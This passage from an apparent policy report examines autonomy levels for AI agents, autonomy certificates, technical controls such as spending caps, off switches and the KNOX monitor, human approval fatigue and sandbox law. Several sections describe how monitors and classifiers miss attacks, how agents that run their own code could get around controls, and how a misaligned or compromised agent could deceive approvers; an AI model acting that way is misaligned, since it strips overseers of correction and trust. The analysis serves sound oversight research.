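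Lassiter and Bent found that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which they consider insufficient. They agree with Feng and colleagues that a test should measure how much involvement an agent requests. Assisted evaluation comes closer to this, but the tester adds help only until the agent succeeds at the task, so the result still depends largely on capability.

To find the upper limit, a tester would have to give the agent cases in which it might exceed its authority. For the refund agent, these might include a claim for $201, a claim for $400 that it could split into two payments of $200, and a large claim that arrives when no approver is on duty. A customer might write that the manager has already agreed, or the clerk might reject a refund to see whether the agent finds another way to pay it. The tester would count unauthorised payments, and a single one would be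 a failure however well the agent did otherwise. No finite set of cases can prove that an agent will never exceed its limit, but the argument that it won't is much stronger if the payment service would itself refuse unauthorised payments.

### Records of use

Records of real use can show how an agent behaves in situations that testers did not think of in trials. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool, by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex.

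The shares with a person involved are upper bounds and probably too high, because Anthropic's own model did the classifying, and in checks it sometimes found a person's involvement where there was none. Anthropic also couldn't link separate calls into a single task, or always distinguish a real payment from a simulated one. But a customer's staff may have reviewed some of the work later without Anthropic seeing it.

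Records are more useful when a company can follow whole sessions, as Anthropic can with Claude Code. An agent's reasons for stopping are especially informative about its level. When Claude Code stopped, 35% of the time it was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which is typical of Level 3. Another 12% of stops were to request missing credentials or access and 11% were to get approval, both typical of Level 4. The refund agent's log could also show whether it consults the clerk or only asks for her signature, and how often she says no.

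But a log covers only situations that have arisen. If no customer has ever claimed $4,000, the shop has no record of how the agent handles such a claim. The results may not carry over to another shop either. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises, so a log from a shop with a careful clerk is weak evidence of how the same agent would act with a careless one.

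Outsiders rarely see such records. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information about 30 widely used agents, including their approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops, but did no testing themselves. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, and developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four agents. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, and four sent substantive comments. A regulator who wants to know an agent's level will have to require the evidence, because developers mostly don't publish it.

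### Autonomy cases and certificates

Feng and colleagues propose a procedure for granting permission based on such evidence. The developer submits a working agent, deployed privately for testing, and an autonomy case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. They model it on the safety case, which engineers use to argue that a system is safe in a given setting. Like a safety case, an autonomy case sets out the objectives, the reasons for thinking the agent meets them, the evidence, and the conditions under which the argument holds.

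For the refund agent, the main objective might be that no refund above $200 leaves the account without an employee's approval. The developer could argue that the payment service rejects larger refunds unless an employee has approved them with her own password. The evidence would include the service's configuration and the results of the tempting cases. The argument would hold only for one version of the model, the four existing tools and this shop.

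A third party then runs its own private tests. The third party might be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. If the agent's behaviour matches the case, the third party issues an autonomy certificate. If not, the developer can revise the agent or the case and try again.

The certificate states the highest level at which the agent may operate with a particular specification (its model, prompts and tools) and environment. Developers store it with the agent's other data so people and other agents can read it before relying on the agent. It should also name the scale it uses, since published scales number their levels differently.

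*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes certifying agents for each task separately, so that permission to compare products doesn't include permission to buy them, and permission to summarise messages doesn't include permission to send them. It also proposes stricter standards for actions that are irreversible, financially important or harmful to third parties if they go wrong. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a separate level for agents that may pass some of their authority to subordinate agents. If the refund agent's certificate didn't mention delegation, the agent might hand a payment to an untested program.

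Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, any change to the specification or the environment can invalidate the certificate, because the tests may no longer describe the agent's behaviour. With a new model, the agent may interpret the same instructions differently and settle most of the repeat claims alone, when it used to ask the clerk about every third claim from the same customer. A new tool, such as access to the supplier accounts, creates situations that the list of reserved actions doesn't cover. A change in the environment can also create such situations, even if the software stays the same. If the shop starts selling $3,000 sofas, for example, the agent will face claims unlike any it met in testing. When a change invalidates the certificate, the developer has to repeat the procedure, though it can be quicker if the change is minor and the case needs little revision.

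This could be burdensome, because a shop that adopted every new model might need several renewals a year, and somebody would have to decide which changes count as minor. *Soei* (2026), which proposes levels for software-writing agents, deals with this by making the level depend on continuing results. At its highest level, an agent may merge and release code unattended, but only with a signed record of where each piece of work came from and a log that others can replay. An agent loses its level automatically if its results fall below the threshold, for instance after a model upgrade. This seems more practical than a fixed expiry date, provided the measurements detect the change before it does much harm.

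*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) lists renewal, suspension, emergency withdrawal and the agent's behaviour during a suspension as still lacking a formal protocol. If the refund agent is suspended, the clerk can approve every payment until the certificate is restored, but a business that had dismissed its clerks would have nobody to do this.

Higher levels should also require harder tests. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) sets a formal rule that each higher level needs more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. The rule is a design requirement rather than a finding, and engineers have to supply the numbers.

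Singh and colleagues propose a weakest-link rule, under which a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. Suppose the refund agent passes a thousand trials with a dummy bank that accepts every payment. The trials may be good evidence about the agent's decisions, but they don't show what it does when a real bank refuses a payment. Under the rule, a certificate couldn't cover that situation, and another thousand trials with the same dummy bank wouldn't help.

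### Making a limit enforceable

Developers and the businesses that use an agent need technical controls to limit what it does, because a certificate doesn't. These controls differ in what they restrict and in whether they rely on the agent to comply.

| Control | Example for the refund agent | What it limits | Does it need the agent's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted tools and accounts | Its login can't open the supplier accounts | Action space | No, if the account system checks the login |
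| Actions reserved for approval | A refund above $200 waits for the clerk | Autonomy | No, if the payment service holds the money; yes, if the agent has to remember to ask |
| Spending cap | It can pay out at most $2,000 a day | Action space | No, if the bank applies the cap |
| Time cap | It stops after an hour until the clerk restarts it | Autonomy | No, if a separate program keeps the time |
| Isolation | It works on copies of the shop's records | Action space | No, as long as the isolation holds |
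| Logs | Each decision goes into a record | Neither, but people can find mistakes later | No, if other software writes them |
| Off switch | The clerk cuts off all its accounts | Neither until someone uses it, then both | No, if it cuts access; yes, if it sends a request to stop |

The strength of a control depends on where developers put it. An instruction to the model to ask before paying more than $200 works only if the model follows it. Developers can instead have the payment service reject such payments without an employee's password, which works whatever the model does, as long as the agent doesn't have the password and can't change the service's settings. An approval rule therefore usually needs restricted accounts to support it.

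Outside software can only enforce a rule if it can detect when the rule is broken. It can check a payment against a $200 limit, but it can't easily detect that the agent should have asked the clerk how to treat a loyal customer. This makes a Level 4 limit easier to enforce than a Level 3 limit, even though Level 3 gives the agent less autonomy. A regulator who doesn't trust the agent to consult people could require approval for a longer list of actions, or restrict the agent to Level 1, where the software can block every action the user hasn't ordered.

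A $200 limit on each payment does little if the agent can make ten payments to the same customer, so the shop also needs a limit per customer and per day. These caps don't involve a person in the decision, so an agent that may spend $2,000 a day without consulting anyone is still at Level 5.

Isolating an agent may protect only some of the systems it could affect. The containers in AutoGen prevent an agent from directly altering the machine it runs on, but by default the agent can still reach the internet. An inspector who finds a container in the code, as Cihon and colleagues did in some applications, can therefore conclude that the developer's computer has some protection, but not much about anyone else's.

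Regulators also have to decide whether to trust an agent's logs. *VET Your Agent* (2025) points out that whoever hosts an agent may be able to override its outputs or produce others in its name. If a shop hosts its own agent, the logs on its computer may therefore not prove what the agent did, and a regulator who relies on them is trusting the shop. The paper proposes ways to authenticate an agent's outputs independently of the host.

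Logs are also more useful if they record people's decisions alongside the agent's. In *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox*, Waseem, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built a prototype platform where companies and universities can test AI together. It requires approval for sensitive roles and keeps the approvals and activity logs as part of each project's evidence, so a later reviewer can see who permitted what. They based the design on interviews and review meetings with industrial partners in Finland, but they haven't shown that the records improve decisions.

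An off switch is the only control a user has over a Level 5 agent. Feng and colleagues don't specify its design or how a user would know when to use it. For the refund agent, the simplest design is to cancel its access to the mailbox and the payment account, which works even if the agent doesn't receive or obey a message to stop. The shop would then need a list of unfinished refunds, since some customers might have been promised money they hadn't received.

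### Checks by outsiders

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) recounts that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported in 2026 that their models had reached real outside systems during tests. A developer's claim that its agent stays within a limit therefore needs independent verification. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the EU's AI Office can get access to models and evaluate them itself. Legal experts are less sure how the Office's powers apply to models that are still in testing.

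An outsider can examine an agent's user interface without access to the model. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators should set rules for the interface, much as several countries already require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. Requiring a visible control also forces developers to change the underlying system, because a pause button works only if the agent can pause.

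They examined 22 agent systems and identified six features that a rule could require:

- The interface shows the agent's reasoning, plans and actions step by step.
- The user can interrupt the agent or take over its work.
- The agent needs the user's direct supervision while it operates among sensitive information, such as on a banking site. They call this watch mode.
- The user can set rules for the agent, including which actions need approval.
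- The user can read and correct what the agent has stored about them.
- If the agent works in isolation, the interface shows this, along with any sign that the isolation has failed.

Some of these features help to establish an agent's level. A product that gives the user no way to take over isn't at Level 2, whatever its developer claims, and an evaluator can check this by trying to take over. Feng, Kim and colleagues want regulators to start with features that developers have little commercial reason to offer. Many products already display the agent's plans because users like to see them. Few report the condition of the agent's isolation, so requiring those reports would be a better use of a rule, although nobody has settled how to measure that condition.

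The study analyzed designs and didn't test whether any of the six features makes people safer. It acknowledges several reasons they might not. For example, a user in watch mode may stop paying attention, and the displayed reasoning may differ from the process that produced the agent's actions. The study recommends testing such rules on real users to catch unintended effects.

Anthropic thinks it is too early to mandate specific forms of interaction with agents. It argues that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety, and that regulators should instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and step in. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in avoiding such requirements. But it mainly objects to compulsory approval, and a rule that users must be able to interrupt an agent would fit its recommendation quite well.

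*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) proposes a more technical system that would let regulators verify an agent's actions without trusting the company that runs it. The system runs agents inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip where the machine's owner can't read or alter what happens, and the chip signs a statement of which software is running. This creates an isolated test environment with a tamper-evident record. The paper calls it a regulatory sandbox, but a regulator would still have to supply the legal programme around it.

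KNOX uses two models. The first, a planner, reads the user's request and lists the expected tool calls in order. It then writes a policy for that request, which specifies the permitted tools, the operating-system operations they may use, the data-protection laws that apply, and stopping conditions such as a time limit. The second model carries out the plan. Before each step, a monitor checks the proposed action against the policy and blocks it if it doesn't match. KNOX records every action and every block in a chain in which each entry depends on the one before, so nobody can change or delete an entry unnoticed. Several regulators can check the record separately without seeing the model's inner workings, which developers regard as trade secrets.

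Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with three small open models on 400 cases involving simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Amazon. The monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan and allowed every one that followed it. It also stopped the agent correctly in every test of the stopping conditions. The monitor alone prevented only 74% of forbidden operations on the operating system, because some took place inside a tool, where it couldn't detect them. Restrictions in the operating system blocked the rest.

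Legal compliance was harder to check because it takes interpretation to decide whether a disclosure of personal data breaks the law. KNOX therefore uses another language model as a judge. KNOX blocked every unlawful disclosure by two of the three models tested, but only 81.8% of those by the third. It also blocked between 4% and 10% of lawful disclosures. A regulator could reasonably rely on the record of which tools an agent used, but treat the legal verdicts as a first screening for a person to review.

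The checks added less than 1% to the running time, not counting the slowdown from the protected hardware itself, which was below 7% in earlier measurements. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle. But the simulated tools returned placeholder answers, so the tests didn't include the unexpected content of a real mailbox. The design also doesn't protect against someone with physical access to the machine. In addition, the chip's signature doesn't directly prove that the operating-system restrictions were switched on, a gap that Duddu and colleagues leave to future work.

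The monitor requires each action to match the plan exactly, including details such as the recipient of a message, which suits some agents better than others. The refund agent has to read a customer's email before it knows which order to look up or how much to pay, so a plan made beforehand could hardly contain those details. Duddu and colleagues accept that KNOX will block some harmless actions, and suggest that regulators could use the share of blocked actions to judge whether an agent is ready for deployment. This makes sense in a test, but less so in a working shop, where a blocked action may keep a customer waiting.

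KNOX also mostly verifies limits on action space. It can prove that the refund agent used only its four tools, but it doesn't check whether a person approved a payment. To verify a Level 4 limit, a regulator would have to add the clerk's approval to the policy as a required step, with a signature that the agent couldn't produce.

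## How limiting autonomy changes risk

Requiring a person to approve an agent's payments reduces losses only as far as that person stops the bad ones. A simple formula separates this effect from the other things that determine how much an agent can lose:

expected loss = number of actions × error rate × share of errors not caught in time × loss per error

The expected loss is an average over many months. An error counts as caught in time if someone finds it early enough to prevent the loss. For a bank transfer, that might be as late as the next morning.

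Suppose an online shop's refund agent handles 10,000 refunds a month and gets 1% of them wrong, and each error costs the shop $200. All figures for the shop in this section are invented. If nobody reviews the refunds, the 100 errors cost the shop $20,000 a month. If clerks review every refund before it goes out and catch 80% of the errors, 20 wrong refunds go out and the shop loses $4,000. If the clerks are tired and catch only 20%, 80 go out and the shop loses $16,000. The agent is at Level 4 in both cases with clerks, so a regulator can't infer the loss from the level.

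If the payment service caps each refund at $100, each wrong refund costs $100 instead of $200.

| | No review | Clerks catch 80% | Clerks catch 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $20,000 | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| $100 cap | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |

The cap halves the loss in every column because it limits the severity of an error at any level of autonomy. Even without a reviewer, a capped agent loses less than an uncapped agent with tired reviewers. But a customer with an honest $180 claim has to wait for an employee to pay the amount above the cap.

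An autonomy limit mainly reduces the share of errors that nobody catches, whereas a better model makes fewer errors. But a better model can also weaken the limit's effect by making reviewers less careful. Suppose the shop buys a model that makes half as many mistakes. The clerks now see only one wrong refund in every 200, so they relax and catch 20% of the errors instead of 80%. Then 40 of the 50 wrong refunds go out, and the loss rises from $4,000 to $8,000.

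### What the formula leaves out

The same average loss can come from errors that are spread out or clustered. If the agent's 100 monthly errors are independent, nearly every month will have between 80 and 120 of them, and the shop can budget for that. If the agent is instead normally perfect, but once in a hundred months a bad update makes it get every refund wrong, the average loss is still $20,000 a month, but the shop loses $2 million in a single month.

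Human review can be most valuable in the second case, even when it is poor. A clerk who catches only one error in five has a 93% chance of catching at least one of the first twelve wrong refunds, and she can then stop the agent. This assumes that she can see the errors and recognises one as a sign of a wider fault. If the agent has misread the refund policy and she has never read it, she may approve all 10,000 refunds. Zheng and colleagues expect that once people set an agent's goals and constraints but no longer supervise its steps, more failures will come from design than from execution. To catch those failures, someone would have to check the instructions before the agent starts.

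The formula also puts a price on every error, which makes little sense for some harms, such as injuries, that nobody can undo. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that commits changes to a software archive, where engineers can restore the old version, with one that sends commands to a chemical plant. Reviewing the first agent's actions afterwards can limit the harm, but an error by the second is "caught in time" only if someone catches it before the command takes effect.

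Deliberate misuse raises the error rate. A fraudster who discovers that the agent pays for cracked lamps without asking for a photograph will send forty such claims and tell others how to do the same. The shop then can't rely on the 1% error rate it measured last month to predict this month's.

Finally, the formula assumes that the agent does nothing to make its errors harder to notice. The clerk usually sees a short summary that the agent wrote, such as "lamp arrived cracked, photograph checked, $60", and she can't tell from it that the photograph belongs to another order. A misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues aims contrary to its user's, could also gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists preventing this as an open problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information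 needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself, and cites research in which people rarely noticed a compromised agent deceiving them. A catch rate measured on honest mistakes therefore greatly overstates how often people would catch such an agent's errors.

### Older research on automation

Psychologists and engineers studied how people supervise machines long before AI agents existed. A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation in tasks such as process control and air traffic control. Most of the experiments didn't report effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and measured how closely the ranks followed the degree of automation. This measure ranges from -1, when more automation always went with a lower rank, to 1, when it always went with a higher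 one.

| Outcome | Average correlation with more automation | Experiments with data |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 | 16 |
| Performance when it breaks down and people take over | -0.34 | 9 |
| Workload that people report | -0.24 | 12 |
| Awareness of what is going on | -0.29 | 11 |

More automation generally helped while it worked and hurt when it failed. The correlations measure how consistent these effects were, not how large they were. The results for workload and awareness were mixed, and awareness rose with automation in two of the eleven experiments.

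The trade-off was much sharper when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, with the correlation for taking over after a breakdown falling to -0.90. That figure comes from only two experiments, so it is fragile. If it holds, it is bad news for approvers, because at Level 4 the agent has already decided and the clerk only has to agree, while at Level 1 she still decides what to do. However, the experiments mostly tested how well people took over from a broken machine, which is closer to what the clerk faces when the shop suspends the agent than to her everyday work of spotting a wrong refund.

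Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the findings apply to complex workplaces. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. In one of the other four, with air traffic controllers, the degree of automation had no measurable effect. In their own experiment, with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator, more automation improved the operators' awareness and didn't change their routine performance. Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether the ranking method can support conclusions about the effects of automation, but accept that the results may be useful for simple work. A refund desk is simpler than a nuclear plant, so the clerk may be closer to the students, although a clerk with years of experience knows her job far better than the students knew their tasks after a few hours' training.

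The same research describes complacency, in which people monitor a machine less carefully because it has worked well for a long time. Whether they notice a failure depends partly on how obvious it is. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) found that drivers reacted quickly to a stop sign, a pedestrian or a braking car, but often did not react when the automation failed while their own car was moving slowly. A wrong refund is hard to notice because it looks just like a correct one.

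### How people approve what AI agents do

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent experiment on approval. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

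The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. In the shop example, the invented clerks caught 20% of errors. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the shop would lose $17,280 a month, and at 5% it would lose $19,000.

Anthropic also tested auto mode on the commands. In this mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) replaces most requests for the user's approval. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 that it let through, so both checks together would have blocked 943. A second check adds less than you would expect from its own success rate when it tends to miss the same things as the first.

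There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment to justify a new default. The testers worked on someone else's code and had nothing at stake, while an engineer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, and a classifier can reach a high catch rate by blocking many harmless ones too. Still, the testers' catch rate fell by more than two thirds during a session. Their lack of personal stake is less able to explain that drop, because it was the same at the start.

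In Anthropic's usage data, people approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. A plan describes what the agent intends to do and gives the user something to disagree with, whereas a single command may mean little without the surrounding work. Users may reject a plan over taste, so the 39% isn't a rate of caught errors, but it suggests that they pay more attention to a few substantive decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

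The information in a request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave them too little information, for example by showing a command that looks routine but runs a script whose contents the user can't see. A refund request can be more informative, because the payment software can display the claim, the photograph and the customer's history next to the sum.

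Many people respond to constant permission requests by switching them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of its command-line version had written standing permissions for shell commands, and most of these permissions were broad enough to allow nearly any command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns developers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, since it may reflect fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the search company Perplexity both name approval fatigue as a core weakness of human confirmation.

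*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, so each request about a routine action leaves less attention for dangerous actions. On this view, a system that sends reviewers five hundred requests a day can be less safe than one that sends five. Reviewers also agreed only moderately about which of 125 agent actions were risky. Measuring how many risky actions reviewers catch first requires agreement on what counts as risky.

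People can also supervise by watching the agent and stepping in, which experienced Claude Code users do more often than newcomers. When Anthropic looked at why users interrupted the agent, the most common reasons were to supply missing context or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Preventing damage isn't listed separately among the top five reasons, although some corrections may have prevented it. Interruption seems to be mainly a way to steer the work. It also suits software, which engineers can test before release, better than payments such as refunds, where the money is gone as soon as the agent sends it.

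Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Less intervention is therefore compatible with better work, but the models also changed during those months, so the figures don't establish that intervening less caused the improvement.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that people in a preliminary study of 12 often failed to notice when their own supervision had lapsed, so a company can't rely on asking its reviewers whether they are paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work gets more complex. It also suggests rotating people between tasks. The shop could also mix known bad refunds into the clerks'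 queue, as the vendor did with the testers, to measure directly how many the clerks catch.

### When one approval separates two levels

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang also question whether a lower autonomy level means lower risk. Some AI companies' safety frameworks treat the ability to complete certain tasks autonomously, such as earning money, as a threshold for higher risk. Suppose one agent earns money alone and another fails the same test because it needs a person's approval at one point. A framework that records only success or failure will rate the second agent safer. But if any user can give that approval with a single click, the two agents pose similar risks.

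In the formula, moving the refund agent from Level 5 to Level 4 changes only the share of errors that somebody catches. If the clerk approves everything, that share is zero and the shop loses $20,000 a month at either level. Level 4 reduces the loss significantly if she can see the customer's history, has enough time to read it and is allowed to refuse the refund.

A tester should therefore try a Level 4 agent both with approval granted and with approval withheld. The first trial shows how much harm the agent could do with a careless approver, and the second shows whether it waits for approval. A regulator who saw only the second might conclude that an agent was harmless when a single approval would let it cause damage.

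Requiring a clerk to approve each refund can still reduce risk even if she isn't good at spotting errors. Her approval creates a record of who allowed the payment and gives her a reason to be careful. The agent also can't issue refunds faster than she approves them, so if it goes wrong at 3 a.m., no refunds go out until morning. These effects disappear if she can approve a hundred refunds at once.

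### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should not build agents at the top of the scale. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. They collected claims about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, sorted them under 14 values such as privacy, safety and efficiency, and considered how giving agents more control affects each one.

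Some researchers conclude that risk rises with the amount of control people give up. One reason is that errors accumulate. A model that misreads a request may choose the wrong tool, and later steps can build on that mistake. Another is that actions that are harmless separately may be harmful together, which makes it hard to write rules against them in advance. People are also more likely to trust a system's mistakes if it is usually right.

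The decisive step is allowing an agent to write and run new code. When developers write all the functions an agent can use, they can block some of them, for instance to stop it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code can act in ways its developers never considered, possibly including getting around the controls people set. Mitchell and colleagues call an agent fully autonomous when it can write and execute its own code beyond predefined constraints. They accept that more autonomous agents may be more helpful and efficient, but they find no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify the risks, and they prefer systems that leave people some control.

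The supporting example is a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, but people compared the warning systems and discovered the mistake.

This definition differs from Level 5 on the working scale. A refund agent that pays every claim unsupervised, using four fixed tools, is at Level 5, but it isn't fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' sense because it can't write new code. A coding agent that asks for approval before running each program is at Level 4 or below, yet it can write new code, which is the ability that worries them most. Their argument is therefore partly about which actions an agent can take, and a regulator who accepted it would have to restrict the code an agent can run as well as require a person to be involved.

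Mitchell and colleagues reason about what could go wrong but don't measure how often it does, so their analysis can't establish how fast risk rises with autonomy or whether the benefits rise faster in some uses. The missile example also describes unusually good conditions for human judgement, because the people involved could compare independent warning systems and had overwhelming reasons to doubt the alarm. A clerk reviewing one summary with 300 more in the queue has no independent source to compare it with and no such reasons to doubt it.

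The main argument against limiting autonomy is that human intervention sometimes makes the result worse, which is why Feng and colleagues make an exception for very complex work. The meta-analysis of automation supports this argument for routine work, where performance mostly improved as machines did more.

Even an alert clerk can refuse correct refunds, an error the formula leaves out. Of the shop's 10,000 refunds, 9,900 are correct. Suppose she catches 80 of the 100 wrong ones, saving $16,000, but also refuses 2% of the correct ones, so 198 customers don't get money they are owed. If each of these refusals costs the shop $100 in complaints and lost business, it loses $19,800, which is more than the review saved. At a refusal rate of 1%, the loss would be $9,900 and the review would be worthwhile. A regulator who counts only the errors that reviewers catch will always find that more review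 is better.

The reply is weaker against Mitchell and colleagues' position than against compulsory approval of every step, because they ask only for some human control, which can include setting constraints in advance and being able to stop the agent. Anthropic's auto mode keeps much of this control. It returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed attacks to defeat the classifier, which still missed 7% of them after improvements. These attacks were more malicious than ordinary use, but anyone who attacks a live system will also design attacks to defeat the classifier.

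It is still disputed whether any work is better done with no person able to intervene. The closed environments that Feng and colleagues describe are the easiest exception to accept, because mistakes there don't affect anyone. For agents that affect outsiders, the arguments for automatic checks support consulting people less often, but give little reason to remove their ability to intervene.

### What a limit buys, and its price

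An autonomy limit works best against errors that a person can recognise in the time available and stop before they do harm. A clerk can easily spot a $4,000 refund for a $40 lamp. A clerk can also easily spot a bad update that makes the agent get every case wrong, and can limit the harm by stopping the agent after the first few cases. A limit also helps when the person knows something the agent doesn't, such as that the shop wants to keep a particular customer.

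Requiring approval does much less to prevent errors that look right, and nothing to prevent harm that occurs before the agent asks. The refund agent reads customers' emails at every level above 0, so the risk of a leak may be the same whether or not it needs approval to pay. Anthropic had its model rate clusters of agent actions for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. These ratings are rough, and some of the trades may have been simulated, but they illustrate how an agent can do something sensitive while following instructions closely.

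Limiting an agent's autonomy does not protect a shop from the employee who approves the agent's actions. A dishonest clerk can order false refunds at Level 1 and approve them at Level 4. Requiring a second employee's signature or capping daily refunds would hinder her more.

Limiting an agent's autonomy can reduce output. Anthropic found that companies' staff who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes than those who didn't. The true effect could be smaller, because productive engineers may have been the first to adopt it and more code isn't always more useful work. Limits also cause delays, which are dangerous in some jobs. For example, an agent that blocks stolen payment cards does little good if each block has to wait through the weekend for a person's approval.

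Reviewers' time also costs money. If checking a refund takes a minute and a clerk costs $30 an hour, checking all 10,000 takes 167 hours and costs $5,000 a month. Alert clerks prevent $16,000 of losses a month, but tired clerks prevent only $4,000, so the shop would be better off without their checks unless it could make their work easier.

The shop could use the same 167 hours to check only the 1,000 most suspicious refunds, at ten minutes each. Suppose these include 70 of the 100 wrong ones, and the clerks catch 80% of them because they have time to look at the photographs and the order history. That stops 56 wrong refunds and leaves a loss of $8,800, compared with $16,000 when tired clerks check everything. The agent would pay the other 9,000 refunds a month without approval, so it would have more autonomy and the shop would lose less. This only works if the shop can tell which refunds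 are suspicious, and the 30 wrong refunds outside the sample would still be paid without review.

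## How regulatory sandboxes work in law and who is liable

Even a well-chosen autonomy limit won't prevent every error, so the law has to settle who may run an agent in a regulated field and who pays when it does harm. Sandbox laws mostly address who may run one. Under the European Union's AI Act, a regulator advises a company and supervises its tests, but the Act's requirements still apply. In Utah, regulators agree not to enforce specific rules against a particular company. Delaware has drafted a bill that would go further by letting an AI agent manage a company whose owner is mostly not liable for its debts.

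### From application to exit

Suppose a small Spanish company has built an agent that screens job applications. The agent reads CVs, emails candidates with questions, rejects some and books interviews for the rest. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) gives software that filters job applicants as an example of a high-risk system. Before the company can sell the agent, it must complete a conformity assessment to show that the agent meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. The company applies to a sandbox to find out what those requirements mean for an agent that writes to candidates by itself.

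*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) divides the sandbox process into 29 activities, from advice before the application to monitoring after the company leaves. Joining is voluntary, and small companies pay nothing for the core services. A company can ask for legal guidance alone or for technical tests as well. The regulator can give the guidance itself but needs technical experts for the tests.

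The European Commission has to set common rules for selection, monitoring and exit under Article 58 of the EU AI Act. It published a draft in December 2025. Delaware's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), gives a clearer idea of what an application might contain. The applicant would have to supply:

- the expected benefit to the public, and the risks to customers and to outsiders
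- a list of every rule from which it wants an exemption
- a testing plan, with dates for entering and leaving the market
- a plan for keeping other people's data secure
- a plan for stopping the agent and meeting outstanding obligations if the state ended the test early
- proof that it has enough capital

The applicant would also swear that it is technically able to shut the agent down. The Secretary of State's office would review the application within ten business days, and a committee would normally decide within 30 days of filing. The committee could extend that deadline once, by up to 30 days. This is a short time to judge an unfamiliar agent, so the quality of the applicant's evidence would matter a great deal.

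In the EU, the company and the regulator then agree on a sandbox plan, which Chapter VI of the EU AI Act defines as a document describing the objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements of the work. The Spanish company's plan might cover 2,000 applications to three employers over six months, with recruiters also judging each application so that the company can compare the results. Because the test involves real candidates, the sandbox plan has to include a real-world testing plan, which specifies where and when the test will run, which groups of people it will involve, and how the company will monitor it.

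The conditions could well include an autonomy limit. For example, the plan could permit Level 4 but require a recruiter to approve every rejection. Without such a condition, the company might switch to automatic rejections halfway through while still testing the same product on the same candidates.

During the test, the regulator gives guidance, looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and checks whether the company's remedies work. For example, if the agent rejected many candidates who took time off to raise children, the company would have to correct this. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) explains that the regulator can suspend the test temporarily or permanently if no effective remedy exists.

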